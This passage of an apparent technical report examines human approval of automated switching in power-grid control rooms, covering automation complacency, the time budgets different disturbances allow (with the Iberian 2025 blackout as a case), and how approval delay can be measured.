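# Complacency and delay when control-room operators approve automated grid switching

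## Control rooms, switching decisions and the approval prompt

Operators in a power-grid control room monitor an electricity network and change how it runs, mostly remotely. Much of this work consists of switching actions, which change how the network is connected. Operators open or close breakers and switches, or connect equipment such as a reactor (a coil that lowers the voltage), to alter the path that power takes or the grid's voltage. Software increasingly works out these actions for them. In one common design, the software proposes an action and carries it out only if a human approves it.

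Operators approve automated switching so that they can catch wrong proposals. But people tend to agree with a system that is usually right, and during a grid disturbance there may not be time to wait for their answer. Most research on this tendency to agree comes from aviation, process plants and laboratory tasks, so applying it to the grid requires some knowledge of what grid operators do.

### What operators do and what they see

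A transmission system operator runs the high-voltage network, often for a whole country, while distribution companies run the medium- and low-voltage networks that reach customers. Sweden has one transmission system operator and about 170 distribution companies, according to *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis on Nordic control rooms. Svensson describes four jobs in a transmission control room. Balancing engineers keep the grid's frequency within limits, switching engineers carry out planned and emergency switching, power system analysts recalculate how much power the network can safely carry, and an engineer on duty has overall responsibility.

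TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, divides the work by seniority instead. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a design thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, describes regular operators who look after one region and do the routine switching, and senior operators who oversee the entire grid and take over difficult cases of congestion. Congestion means that the flow on a line or transformer is near or above its limit.

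Operators' screens show live measurements, breaker positions, lists of alarms, weather and demand forecasts, and simulation results. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written from inside the French transmission operator RTE, describes a "supervise everything" approach spread over dozens of screens. RTE's operators had little software that suggested what to do. They thought of a remedy from experience, tried it in a simulator and then carried it out. Software that proposes actions takes over the first step, and the value of an approval depends heavily on whether the operator still tries the remedy in a simulator.

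An operator may carry out a switching action by remote command or by telephoning someone in a substation. Koster notes that even a routine switch operation needs coordination with staff on site, because it can endanger people doing maintenance nearby.

### One feeder and one fault

A feeder is a medium-voltage line that carries power from a substation to a few thousand customers. In this example, feeder A has a breaker at the substation that can disconnect it, and two switches, S1 and S2, that divide it into sections 1, 2 and 3. A tie switch at the far end of section 3 can connect feeder A to a neighbouring feeder, B, which has its own supply. The tie switch is normally open, so each feeder serves its own customers.

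A tree falls on section 2. Protection relays open the breaker within a fraction of a second, without anyone's approval, and all three sections lose power. The operator has to locate the fault, open S1 and S2 to isolate section 2, close the breaker to restore section 1, and close the tie switch so that feeder B supplies section 3. Only the customers on section 2 then have to wait for the repair crew.

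Suppose feeder B can carry 400 amperes and section 3 draws 90. If feeder B already carries 280, the total comes to 370 and the plan works. On a hot evening, when feeder B already carries 340, the same plan brings the total to 430, and feeder B may trip as well. A mistake about the fault's location is worse. If the fault is actually in section 3, closing the tie switch connects feeder B directly to it, feeder B's breaker opens, and customers unaffected by the tree lose their supply. Closing the tie switch before opening S2 has the same result even when the location is right.

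### Surviving the loss of any one element

A feeder like this can be allowed to fail and then be restored. Transmission operators cannot accept that for the network that supplies whole regions, so they follow a stricter rule, called N-1, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a transformer. N-0 refers to the grid with every element working.

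The arithmetic is simple for two parallel lines that can each carry 500 megawatts. If they carry 450 between them, either can fail and the other copes. At 600 they still look comfortable, since each carries 300, or 60% of its limit. But the loss of one would put 600 megawatts on a line built for 500, which is 120%. Koster reports that TenneT's planners treat about half of the physical capacity as usable for this reason, and that operators sometimes knowingly go as far as 120% in the N-1 calculation. They allow overhead lines a little more leeway than underground cables, which cool less well. (Half is the right fraction for a pair. Three equal parallel lines could use two thirds.)

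Power divides among the available paths according to their impedance, roughly their resistance to alternating current. Opening a coupler between two busbars, the metal bars that connect lines in a substation, can therefore shift the flow on distant lines. Sometimes a wrong switching action immediately overloads one of those lines, and the operator sees it. A mistake is more dangerous when it is hidden because every live reading stays within its limits, even though the grid no longer has the margin to withstand the next failure. If lightning then knocks out a line, its flow moves to a neighbouring line that cannot carry it, that line trips, and the failure can spread into a blackout.

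An approver has to simulate the possible outages to tell such an action from a good one, because live measurements alone do not show the difference. Koster describes how operators in critical situations give up redundancy on purpose, for instance to isolate a congested pocket of the grid. The approver therefore cannot simply reject every action that breaks the N-1 rule, and has to judge in each case whether the risk is worth taking.

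### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale for sharing decisions between a human and a computer. They were writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table applies the scale to the fault on feeder A, using the wording Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

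| Level | What the machine does | What the operator does on feeder A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Locates the fault, plans the switching and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses from every possible switching sequence |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among, say, three sequences and carries one out |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Carries out the suggested sequence or a different one |
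| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Checks the proposed sequence, then approves or rejects it |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | Has, say, 60 seconds to stop the sequence |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Reads that feeder B now supplies section 3 |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Learns of the switching by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | Learns of the switching only if the software reports it |
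| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Has no part in it |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 can run on identical software. They differ in what happens when the operator does nothing.

At level 5, a prompt shows the whole sequence: open S1 and S2, close the breaker, close the tie switch. Before approving it, a careful operator compares the stated fault location with other evidence, looks up the load on feeder B and checks that no crew is working on the line. If she is on the telephone and does not answer the prompt, sections 1 and 3 stay without power. This arrangement, known in the literature as management by consent, is called approval in this report.

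At level 6, the same sequence appears with a countdown, and the switches move when it ends unless the operator vetoes the plan. This veto window is a form of management by exception. A distracted operator no longer delays the restoration, but a wrong plan also goes ahead if nobody catches it in time.

At level 7, automatic action, the software restores the supply and then reports what it did. The operator can still find a mistake, but if the tie switch has closed onto a fault, feeder B is already out and the operator has to recover from the outage.

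Advance approval has no level of its own on the scale. An engineer might authorise the software, weeks before a storm, to supply section 3 from feeder B whenever the fault is in section 2 and feeder B carries less than 300 amperes. During the storm, the software operates as it would at level 7. A human has still made the judgement, with time to think but without knowing the specific conditions that night. A scheme can also mix levels, for example by isolating the fault automatically but requiring approval before closing the tie switch. The appropriate level for each action depends on the time available and how well approvers check.

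### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually while attending to other work. Suppose an operator has approved two hundred restoration plans, all of them correct. During a storm, with the phones ringing, she stops checking the load display for feeder B before approving a plan. She is being complacent even if that plan is correct, so a record without accidents cannot rule out complacency.

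Automation bias means giving automated advice too much weight relative to other information, or relying on it instead of looking for other information. For example, a field crew might radio that a conductor is down in section 3, near the far end of the feeder, while the software locates the fault in section 2. An operator showing this bias would accept the software's location and not call the crew back.

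If she then approves the plan and the tie switch closes onto the fault, she has made a commission error, which means following automated advice that was wrong. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. On feeder B, a frozen sensor might go on showing 280 amperes while the true load climbs past 400. The overload alarm does not sound, and the operator does nothing, although the heat and the readings at the substation both suggest an overload. An approval prompt can guard only against commission errors, because in an omission error the operator receives no prompt.

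Koster lists both errors as forms of automation bias and treats complacency as a separate hazard, in which operators disengage and then respond slowly to unexpected events. This part of the thesis draws on general research, not observations at TenneT. Marot and colleagues were also making a prediction when they warned that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely too heavily on a system and gradually lose their expertise. The reasons trained people do this are better documented in other industries.

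### Where AI stands in control rooms

The best-documented case on the grid is GridOptions, a tool that TenneT uses to plan switching against congestion. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. The first version, described by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues in *GridOptions Tool*, covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have strained the lines. The software uses the next day's forecasts to calculate power flows for the permitted arrangements of those substations, both with everything working and with single elements out of service. It discards arrangements that cause overloads and combines the rest into schedules for the day, balancing the loading of the lines against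 the amount of switching. It then narrows the schedules to 20 or 30 that differ from one another, and TenneT's regular simulator checks those in full.

The operator chooses from a table that shows the strategies hour by hour, with overloads in colour. Fairly simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. In the first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist, to be revised perhaps once a month after discussion with them, rather than a new set each day. One reason was computing time. The other was that operators must understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it, and a new set every day would overload them. The second reason matters when planning an approval step, because a prompt during a disturbance may present an equally unfamiliar plan with far less time to study it.

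GridOptions is at level 3, where the tool offers a few options and humans make and carry out every decision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing evidence for and against several options, instead of the single recommendation that other tools offer to accept or reject, reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, but the trial of the tool did not test it. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) observed all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. All eight completed the 11 set tasks, some with help, and their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. The paper notes that none of the situations contained a poor recommendation, so the trial gives no detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that an approver rejects. In recorded sessions with three of the operators, they sometimes skipped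 the last step, opening the substation drawing to read the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping it is sensible with a fixed shortlist, but an altered action would show at that step.

Other tools for rearranging the grid are spreading. NESO, the system operator of Great Britain, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with such tools partly developed and in operation, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. One obstacle is speed. GridOptions is restricted to day-ahead use because of its long computing time, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates a faster assistant that searches for remedies as soon as a simulated grid of 118 substations becomes unsafe. The assistant too leaves the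 final decision to the operator.

The newest survey of the field, *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), summarises the papers for the 2026 session of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. One system, aLLarMa, uses a large language model to answer operators' questions about alarms and the network, and only provides information. Another, in the Nagano region of Japan, uses neural networks and other learned models to recommend voltage settings during live operation, and has reduced how often capacitors, reactors and transformer taps have to move. The report calls it a controller that recommends settings, which leaves unclear whether it applies them itself or waits for an operator. A buyer of such a system should settle that point first. The session also includes interviews with European transmission operators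 about why promising academic tools fail in practice. Many of these tools ignore constraints such as N-1 security, voltage limits, coordination with neighbouring grids or whether a switch can move at all. Proposals that reach an operator for approval can be wrong in the same ways.

The systems that clearly act on the grid on their own mostly follow fixed rules or conventional calculation. Protection relays are the oldest. System integrity protection schemes, which a CIGRE working group has examined alongside the N-1 rule, disconnect generators or customers when a predefined disturbance occurs. In the Nordic countries, Svensson describes software that can now call up reserve power, which operators used to order mainly by telephone. This software changes production but does not operate switches. Utilities have so far used AI mainly for other work. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power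 demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use it for forecasting and setting maintenance priorities, and that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit have held back wider deployment. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports that 15 Nordic grid operators who answered a questionnaire regarded automation as essential but worried about reliability, stress and skills. Svensson's 2025 thesis describes a questionnaire that also drew 15 answers. All 15 respondents expected highly automated tools to become more common, 12 thought such tools would make their tasks more efficient, and nine were optimistic about them. Only four were satisfied with the tools they had.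 Contact persons at the grid companies passed the questionnaire on to an unknown number of people, so the figures are weak evidence about Nordic operators as a whole.

In the written answers, one operator complained that the alarm system gives many events the same priority, which makes it hard to know what to react to. An approval prompt would compete with those alarms for attention. Another operator said that staff double-check everything and wished they did not have to: "In a perfect world, we calculate and model once and trust the processes."

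## Working out how long the grid allows for a decision

Some disturbances leave no time for double-checking. The time budget for a switching action is the time from the start of a disturbance until the action can no longer prevent the harm. It can be a tenth of a second or several hours. An approval step that suits an overloaded line would be too slow for a short circuit, so a designer has to work out the budget for each type of action separately.

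### From a deadline to the time left for approval

The calculation starts from the moment of harm, such as when a relay will disconnect a power plant or a hot conductor will sag too close to the ground. Equipment needs time to move, so the last useful command comes earlier than that. Software also needs time to detect the disturbance and prepare a proposal. Two subtractions give the time a human can have:

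time budget = time until the harm − time the action needs to take effect

time left for approval = time budget − time to detect the disturbance and prepare a proposal

Suppose high voltage will trip a wind farm's relay 60 seconds after a disturbance, and a reactor needs 10 seconds to connect and lower the voltage. The time budget is 50 seconds. If the software takes 15 seconds to produce its proposal, the operator has 35. If the operator takes 40 seconds to approve the right action, the reactor takes effect five seconds after the wind farm disconnects.

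The time until harm changes with the state of the grid, so a designer should use the shortest credible value rather than the average. Typical figures below that have no named source reflect common engineering practice. The figures that apply to a particular control room are in its grid code, relay settings and equipment ratings.

### Short circuits

During a short circuit near a power plant, the voltage drops so far that the generator can hardly deliver any power. The turbine keeps driving it, so the rotor speeds up and its angle moves ahead of the rest of the grid. If the angle passes a certain limit, the rotor cannot return to synchronism after the fault is cleared, and the plant has to disconnect.

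For a generator at full output that can deliver nothing during the fault, the longest tolerable fault lasts

t = √(4 × H × (δc − δ0) / ω)

Here H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the rotor's stored energy could supply the generator's rated output. δ0 is the rotor's angle before the fault, δc is the largest angle from which it can recover, and ω is 314 radians per second on a 50 Hz grid. With H = 4 seconds, δ0 = 30 degrees (0.52 radians) and δc = 80 degrees (1.39 radians), the result is 0.21 seconds.

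A relay on a high-voltage line typically detects a fault in 20 to 40 milliseconds, and the breaker interrupts the current in another 40 to 60. That leaves about a tenth of a second of margin. If the breaker sticks and its neighbours have to open instead, most of that margin is lost. Operators can't act in so short a time, so engineers make the decision months earlier, when they choose the relay settings.

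### Loss of a generator

When a large plant trips, the remaining generators make up the missing power from the energy of their spinning rotors. The rotors slow down, and the grid's frequency falls with them. The initial rate of fall is

f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power, H the average inertia constant of the generators still running and S their combined rating. On a 50 Hz grid that loses 1.5 gigawatts (GW), with H = 4 seconds and S = 30 gigavolt-amperes (GVA), the rate is 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 Hz per second. The frequency would reach 49 Hz in about 3.2 seconds if nothing responded. At 49 Hz, grids in continental Europe start to disconnect customers automatically, a measure known as load shedding.

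The straight-line estimate is pessimistic because it leaves out several automatic responses. Governors on the remaining generators open their valves, batteries inject power, and motors draw less as they slow down. In a healthy grid of this size, these responses should stop the fall well above 49 Hz. Operators act only over the following minutes, when they call up reserves to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz.

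Losing 1.5 GW leaves very different amounts of time on different grids. With 300 GVA of generators connected, the frequency would take 32 seconds to fall to 49 Hz. In a 3 GVA area that breaks away while importing 1.5 GW, it would take 0.32 seconds. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes an incident of the second kind. After an overloaded 220-kilovolt line disconnected, the area's two remaining connections tripped. Load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed at once. A designer who calculates the time available for the intact grid will therefore overestimate how much remains after it splits.

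### Fast and slow voltage changes

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the supply and the grid's coils and capacitors in every cycle without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that coils absorb reactive power and lower voltage, while capacitors produce it and raise voltage. A lightly loaded transmission line behaves like a capacitor. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to correct voltage problems near where they occur.

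Many power plants absorb reactive power. If the voltage at such a plant stays above its relay's setting for longer than the relay's delay, the relay disconnects the plant. The grid then loses that absorption, so the voltage rises at neighbouring plants, and their relays may trip in turn.

The budget for stopping this cascade depends on those relay delays. Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, simulated it on four model grids with relay delays of up to one second. The upper figure matches a North American standard, which requires wind, solar and similar plants to stay connected for one second when the voltage exceeds 110% of normal. Equipment protection can act in 0.16 seconds or less. On the other side of the race, the model assumes these delays before each control begins to act:

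| Control | Assumed delay |
|---|---|
| STATCOM (an electronic device that absorbs or supplies reactive power) | 20 milliseconds |
| Voltage regulator on a conventional generator | 50 milliseconds |
| Reactive power setting of a wind or solar plant | 100 milliseconds |
| Electronically controlled reactor | 150 milliseconds |
| Manually switched reactor | 30 seconds |

In one simulation, the disconnection of a large load immediately pushed the voltage at a plant above its relay's setting. With no response, the relay disconnected the plant after 0.16 seconds, and nine more plants followed. When the plants' own controls absorbed more reactive power, the voltage fell and the relay reset 28 milliseconds before it would have tripped. The fast controls could protect every plant if relay delays were 0.16 seconds or more. With delays of 20 milliseconds or less, some relays on each grid would trip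 before any control could respond, and only a step taken before the disturbance would help.

The 30 seconds for a manually switched reactor is assumed rather than measured in a control room. The conclusion hardly depends on this figure, because an operator would have to be thirty times faster to act before the slowest relay in the model.

Operators may also be unable to tell how close this deadline is. A plant's relay often measures the voltage on the low-voltage side of its transformer, while the control room monitors the transmission side. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) proposes software that calculates whether the next trip or switching action would push any relay above its setting. If it would, the operator can lower the voltage while the grid is still stable, and may have minutes to check the proposed action.

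A voltage collapse can be slower. After the loss of an important line, the voltage drops and customers' equipment draws somewhat less power, which eases the strain. Transformers then adjust in steps to restore the customers' voltage, so demand recovers and the transmission voltage falls further. These steps typically begin after about half a minute and continue for several minutes, during which an operator can connect capacitors, stop the transformers from adjusting or disconnect some load. If many motors stall, such as those in air conditioners, the voltage can collapse in seconds.

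### Overloaded lines

An overloaded conductor heats up, stretches and sags. It can then touch a tree or lose strength permanently. Because metal takes time to heat, a line can carry more than its continuous limit for a while. A simple estimate of the time until it reaches its maximum temperature is

t = τ × ln((Tend − Tstart) / (Tend − Tmax))

where Tstart is the conductor's temperature before the overload, Tend the temperature it would eventually reach and Tmax its limit. The time constant τ describes how quickly it heats, and ten minutes is a reasonable value for a large overhead conductor.

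In the earlier example, two parallel lines each carry 60% of their limit until one fails and the other has to carry 120%. Heating grows roughly with the square of the current. If the air is at 20°C and a line at its full continuous limit settles at its maximum of 80°C, the surviving line is at about 42°C before the failure and would end up at about 106°C after it. It passes 80°C after nine minutes. If it had been at 90% before the failure, it would have started at 69°C and passed 80°C after only 3.6 minutes.

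Operators do not normally make this calculation during an event. They use a rating that allows a specified overload for a set time, commonly between a few minutes and half an hour. Even so, nine minutes is about 170 times as long as the 3.2 seconds in the frequency example.

The choice of remedy affects how much of the nine minutes remains for approval. If power plants need six minutes to change their output, three minutes remain. Opening a busbar coupler might take 30 seconds, which leaves eight and a half minutes. Switching actions that the software finds quickly are therefore better suited to approval than slower remedies for the same overload.

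Operators can also run out of time when they have minutes to act. At about three in the morning on 28 September 2003, a line carrying power from Switzerland to Italy arced to a tree and disconnected. Its flow moved to other lines and overloaded one of them, which could tolerate the load for about 15 minutes. The Swiss operators telephoned their Italian colleagues after roughly ten minutes to ask for lower imports. The reduction came too late and was too small, and the second line failed about 24 minutes after the first. Italy lost its remaining connections within seconds, and some 56 million people lost power. No software had proposed a remedy, and the operators had used most of the 15 minutes recognising the problem and agreeing on one by telephone.

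If a failure causes no overloads but leaves the grid in breach of the N-1 rule, the deadline depends on the chance that another element will fail before operators restore the margin. North American reliability standards allow at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of the limits that protect against cascading failures.

### Restoring customers

When customers have already lost power, no physical process sets a sharp deadline. On feeder A, the customers on sections 1 and 3 wait until someone restores their supply. Regulators create a softer deadline. Many European countries count an interruption in their reliability statistics only if it lasts longer than three minutes, which gives distribution companies a reason to restore supply automatically.

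After a large blackout, operators rebuild the grid over many hours, but their time is still limited because substations and communication systems run on batteries or emergency generators. After the Iberian blackout of 2025, voice communications failed at some distribution companies and power plants, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The investigators recommended backup communications that last at least 24 hours. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid also failed, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring ones. Operators usually have time to check a switching action at this stage, and a mistake can delay restoration by hours.

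### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in continental Spain and Portugal was the first in Europe caused by a cascade of overvoltage trips. A panel of 49 experts carried out the official investigation and published its final report in March 2026.

The trouble began when power and voltage oscillated across the grid twice between 12:03 and 12:22. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. At 12:32:00 the voltage began to climb again. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so their absorption fell too.

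ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the findings, gives the main sequence:

| Time | Seconds after the first large trip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | 355 MW of generation trips near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | 928 MW trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
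| 12:33:21 | 24 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open |

The last link to France, a direct-current line, opened at 12:33:24, and Spain and Portugal were without power. The order of events within each second is less certain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that not all recordings had accurately synchronised clocks. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* puts the two trips near Badajoz 0.36 seconds apart. This uncertainty is too small to change the time available for a human decision.

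Operators had 19 seconds between the Granada trip and the next large loss, or 76 seconds counting from the start of the voltage rise, though to use the longer period they would have had to recognise the danger early. Just before the trip, the transmission voltage near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts, according to Albustami and Taha, which was below the Spanish limit of 435. The equipment that tripped was responding to the voltage on its own side of the transformer. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), a reprint of part of the panel's report, gives 16 seconds above 110% of normal voltage. That was too brief for Europe's incident classification, which counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

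Spain had reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. According to ENTSO-E, operators did not connect the rest in time because manual switching required processing time. They had disconnected some of these reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. Albustami and Taha report that the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and that only equipment that continuously adjusts its reactive power could have limited the voltage in that time. If connecting a reactor by hand takes 30 seconds, as assumed in the simulations above, a command given at the moment of the Granada trip would have taken effect three seconds after the last link to France opened.

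Load shedding started automatically, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, where falling frequency sets the deadline. In this case, disconnecting customers also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Bialek notes that this pushed the voltage higher, although blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with Europe even with significantly more inertia. A designer who had used the frequency formula to set the time budget would have been tracking frequency when the problem was rising voltage.

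The software would also have needed to be fast. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says that control-room programs that check for dangerous failures typically run every five, ten or fifteen minutes. A program that runs every five minutes cannot reliably propose switching a reactor within 19 seconds, however quickly the operator approves. Spanish operators also made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, including disconnecting 17 reactors within ten minutes, and each action made the latest program results less accurate. EPRI, an American research institute, wrote the review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities that have power plants in Spain and a stake in who is blamed, but its point about how often the programs run applies to control rooms generally.

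Trade press reports differ on how strongly the panel recommended automatic activation. Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended that transmission operators implement automatic control of reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a milder request to analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. France already switches about half of its reactors automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

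Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, had objected to relying on reactors nine months before the final report. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), it said that its reactors and capacitors had worked correctly but were "unsuitable instruments for offsetting the absence of dynamic control". It blamed power plants that had not absorbed as much reactive power as the rules required. After the final report, the company insisted that it "did not fail" and that Spain was already carrying out many of the recommendations.

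The technical part of this argument is sound. A reactor is either connected or disconnected, so it cannot follow a voltage that swings up and down, and the panel agreed that the last 38 seconds required continuous control. But faster switching might still have helped. According to EPRI, 35 reactive power devices in Sweden switched automatically during a seven-second fault in 2022 and helped prevent a collapse. The panel's simulations also showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the Iberian cascade. It is less clear how much of that reserve automatic reactors could have supplied in time. Spain has since concentrated on continuous control. By May 2026, plants with a combined capacity of 14.5 GW could adjust their reactive power to hold a voltage set by the operator, according to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026).

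The Iberian blackout is evidence about delay but not about complacency, because no software proposed connecting the reactors. The operators had to work out each action themselves, so a prompt with a ready plan might have been faster. But even a prompt that appeared at the moment of the Granada trip would have left less than 19 seconds to notice it, check it, answer it and connect the reactor.

### Decisions by time budget

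The table lists common decisions by the time available, shortest first. The last column refers only to approval during the event, since engineers can authorise an automatic response beforehand in every case.

| Decision | What sets the deadline | Typical time budget | Who or what acts today | Time for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a short circuit on a high-voltage line | Generators fall out of step | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds | Protection relays | No |
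| Keep a plant from tripping on high voltage | The delay of the plant's relay | Up to about 1 second | Plant controls and STATCOMs | No |
| Make up for a lost generator | Frequency reaches 49 Hz | About 3 seconds in the worked example, longer on larger grids | Governors and batteries, then load shedding | No |
| Connect a reactor during a fast voltage rise | More plants trip | Less than 19 seconds after the first large trip in Spain | Operators in Spain in 2025; automatic switching for about half of French reactors | Only if a warning comes before the first trip |
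| Stop a slow voltage collapse | Transformers restore demand | Half a minute to several minutes | Operators and some automatic schemes | Sometimes |
| Relieve an overloaded overhead line | The conductor heats and sags | A few minutes to half an hour | Mostly operators | Usually, if the proposal comes quickly |
| Restore the N-1 margin | Another element may fail | Up to 30 minutes under North American rules | Operators | Yes |
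| Resupply healthy sections of a feeder | Customers are without power | Minutes to hours | Operators and some automatic schemes | Yes, while customers wait |
| Rebuild the grid after a blackout | Backup power runs down | Hours | Operators | Yes |
| Choose the next day's switching plan | The forecast congestion begins | Hours | Operators, with tools such as GridOptions | Yes |

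## Measuring how long an approval takes and what the delay costs

A designer who has worked out the time budget still needs to know the approval delay, which is the time added while a real operator notices, checks and answers a prompt.

### The steps between a fault and a moved switch

The table shows what happens on feeder A after the tree falls on section 2. The times are invented to illustrate how the same plan can take two minutes on a quiet evening and seven in a storm.

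| Step | What happens | Quiet evening | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data arrive | Sensors report the fault and the software prepares a plan | 15 s | 30 s |
| Notice | The operator sees the prompt | 5 s | 90 s |
| Understand | She works out what has failed | 20 s | 60 s |
| Check | She compares the plan with the load on feeder B and the list of crews at work | 45 s | 90 s |
| Consult | She calls a field crew, if necessary | 0 s | 120 s |
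| Answer | She approves or rejects the plan | 5 s | 5 s |
| Equipment moves | The switches and the breaker operate | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | | 120 s | 425 s |

Automatic action would need only the first and last steps, which take 45 seconds on the quiet evening and 60 in the storm. The remaining steps make up the approval delay, which is 75 seconds on the quiet evening and just over six minutes in the storm.

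Software can shorten several of the human steps, though a faster approval button would save almost no time. The software can put the sensor readings, the load on feeder B and the crew list on one screen, run the power-flow calculation before the prompt appears, and send the plan to a field crew while the operator is still reading it.

Software cannot make an operator finish a telephone call or a crew answer the radio, although a distinctive sound may get the operator's attention. Understanding the situation is the hardest step to speed up safely. An operator who reads only the software's explanation will answer sooner, but if the software has put the fault in the wrong section, its explanation will be wrong too. To catch the mistake, she has to take the time to check other evidence.

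Some products ask for approval only in difficult cases. Oracle's *Manage Automatic Fault Recovery (FLISR)* (2021) describes restoration software that, in automatic mode, carries out its plan unless it predicts an overload, in which case it waits for an operator to review the switching. A utility that uses this mode should expect longer approval times than it measured on routine plans, because operators no longer review the easy ones.

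A utility can measure most of the steps in an approval from logs of when the prompt appeared, when the operator opened it, when she answered and when the switches moved. If operators do not have to open the prompt, the log cannot show how long they took to notice it and how long they took to decide, so someone has to watch them work in a simulator. Prompts that nobody answered should be counted as late answers, because leaving them out makes the delay look shorter than it is.

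Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a similar timeline wherever a nuclear plant relies on an operator to start a safety system. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, distinguishes when the plant alerts the operator, when she is ready to act, when she finishes and the latest time the safety system can start. The estimate has to include the time she needs to finish her current task and make sense of the alarms. ONR also recommends testing whether a foreseeable delay would cause a sudden jump in harm, known as a cliff-edge effect.

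### Why late answers matter more than the average

When an approval has a hard deadline, the consequences of delay jump once the deadline passes, so an average response time can be misleading. In the wind farm example, the operator had 35 seconds to approve connecting a reactor. Suppose a utility records 100 responses to such prompts. In 90 cases the operator is at her desk and answers in 15 seconds, and in the other ten she is on the telephone and takes two minutes. The average is 25.5 seconds, well within the limit, but the wind farm still disconnects ten times.

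A better display might cut the quick answers from 15 seconds to 10. The average would fall to 21 seconds, and the wind farm would still disconnect ten times. A colleague who could answer during the telephone calls would do more good, even if the average hardly changed. For a hard deadline, a designer should therefore measure

share of late approvals = P(approval delay > time left for approval)

where P is the probability over the conditions in which the prompt will actually appear.

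Showing that late answers are rare takes many trials. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of answers will arrive in time, a utility needs 59 trials in a row without a late answer, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. To claim at the same confidence that at least 99% will arrive in time, it needs 299. Few control rooms see that many emergencies of one kind, so most of the trials have to take place in a simulator, with telephone calls, alarms and competing prompts. Routine approvals would provide trials faster but would leave out the conditions that make answers late.

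Delays in different steps also tend to occur together. A storm keeps the operator on the telephone, fills the alarm list and ties up the crews. An analyst who treats these delays as independent will underestimate how often the total delay is too long.

### What waiting cost in 266 American restorations

The average matters more when customers have already lost power, because every minute of waiting then prolongs the outage. Utilities measure this in customer minutes, the number of customers without power multiplied by the minutes each one waits. If sections 1 and 3 of feeder A serve 2,000 customers, the approval delay in the storm adds about 12,000 customer minutes.

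The most direct comparison of approved and automatic switching is in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), which covers 266 events at five utilities between April 2013 and March 2014. In each event, software helped locate and isolate a fault and restore power to customers on healthy sections. Automatic actions typically took less than a minute, while actions that an operator had to validate could take five minutes or more.

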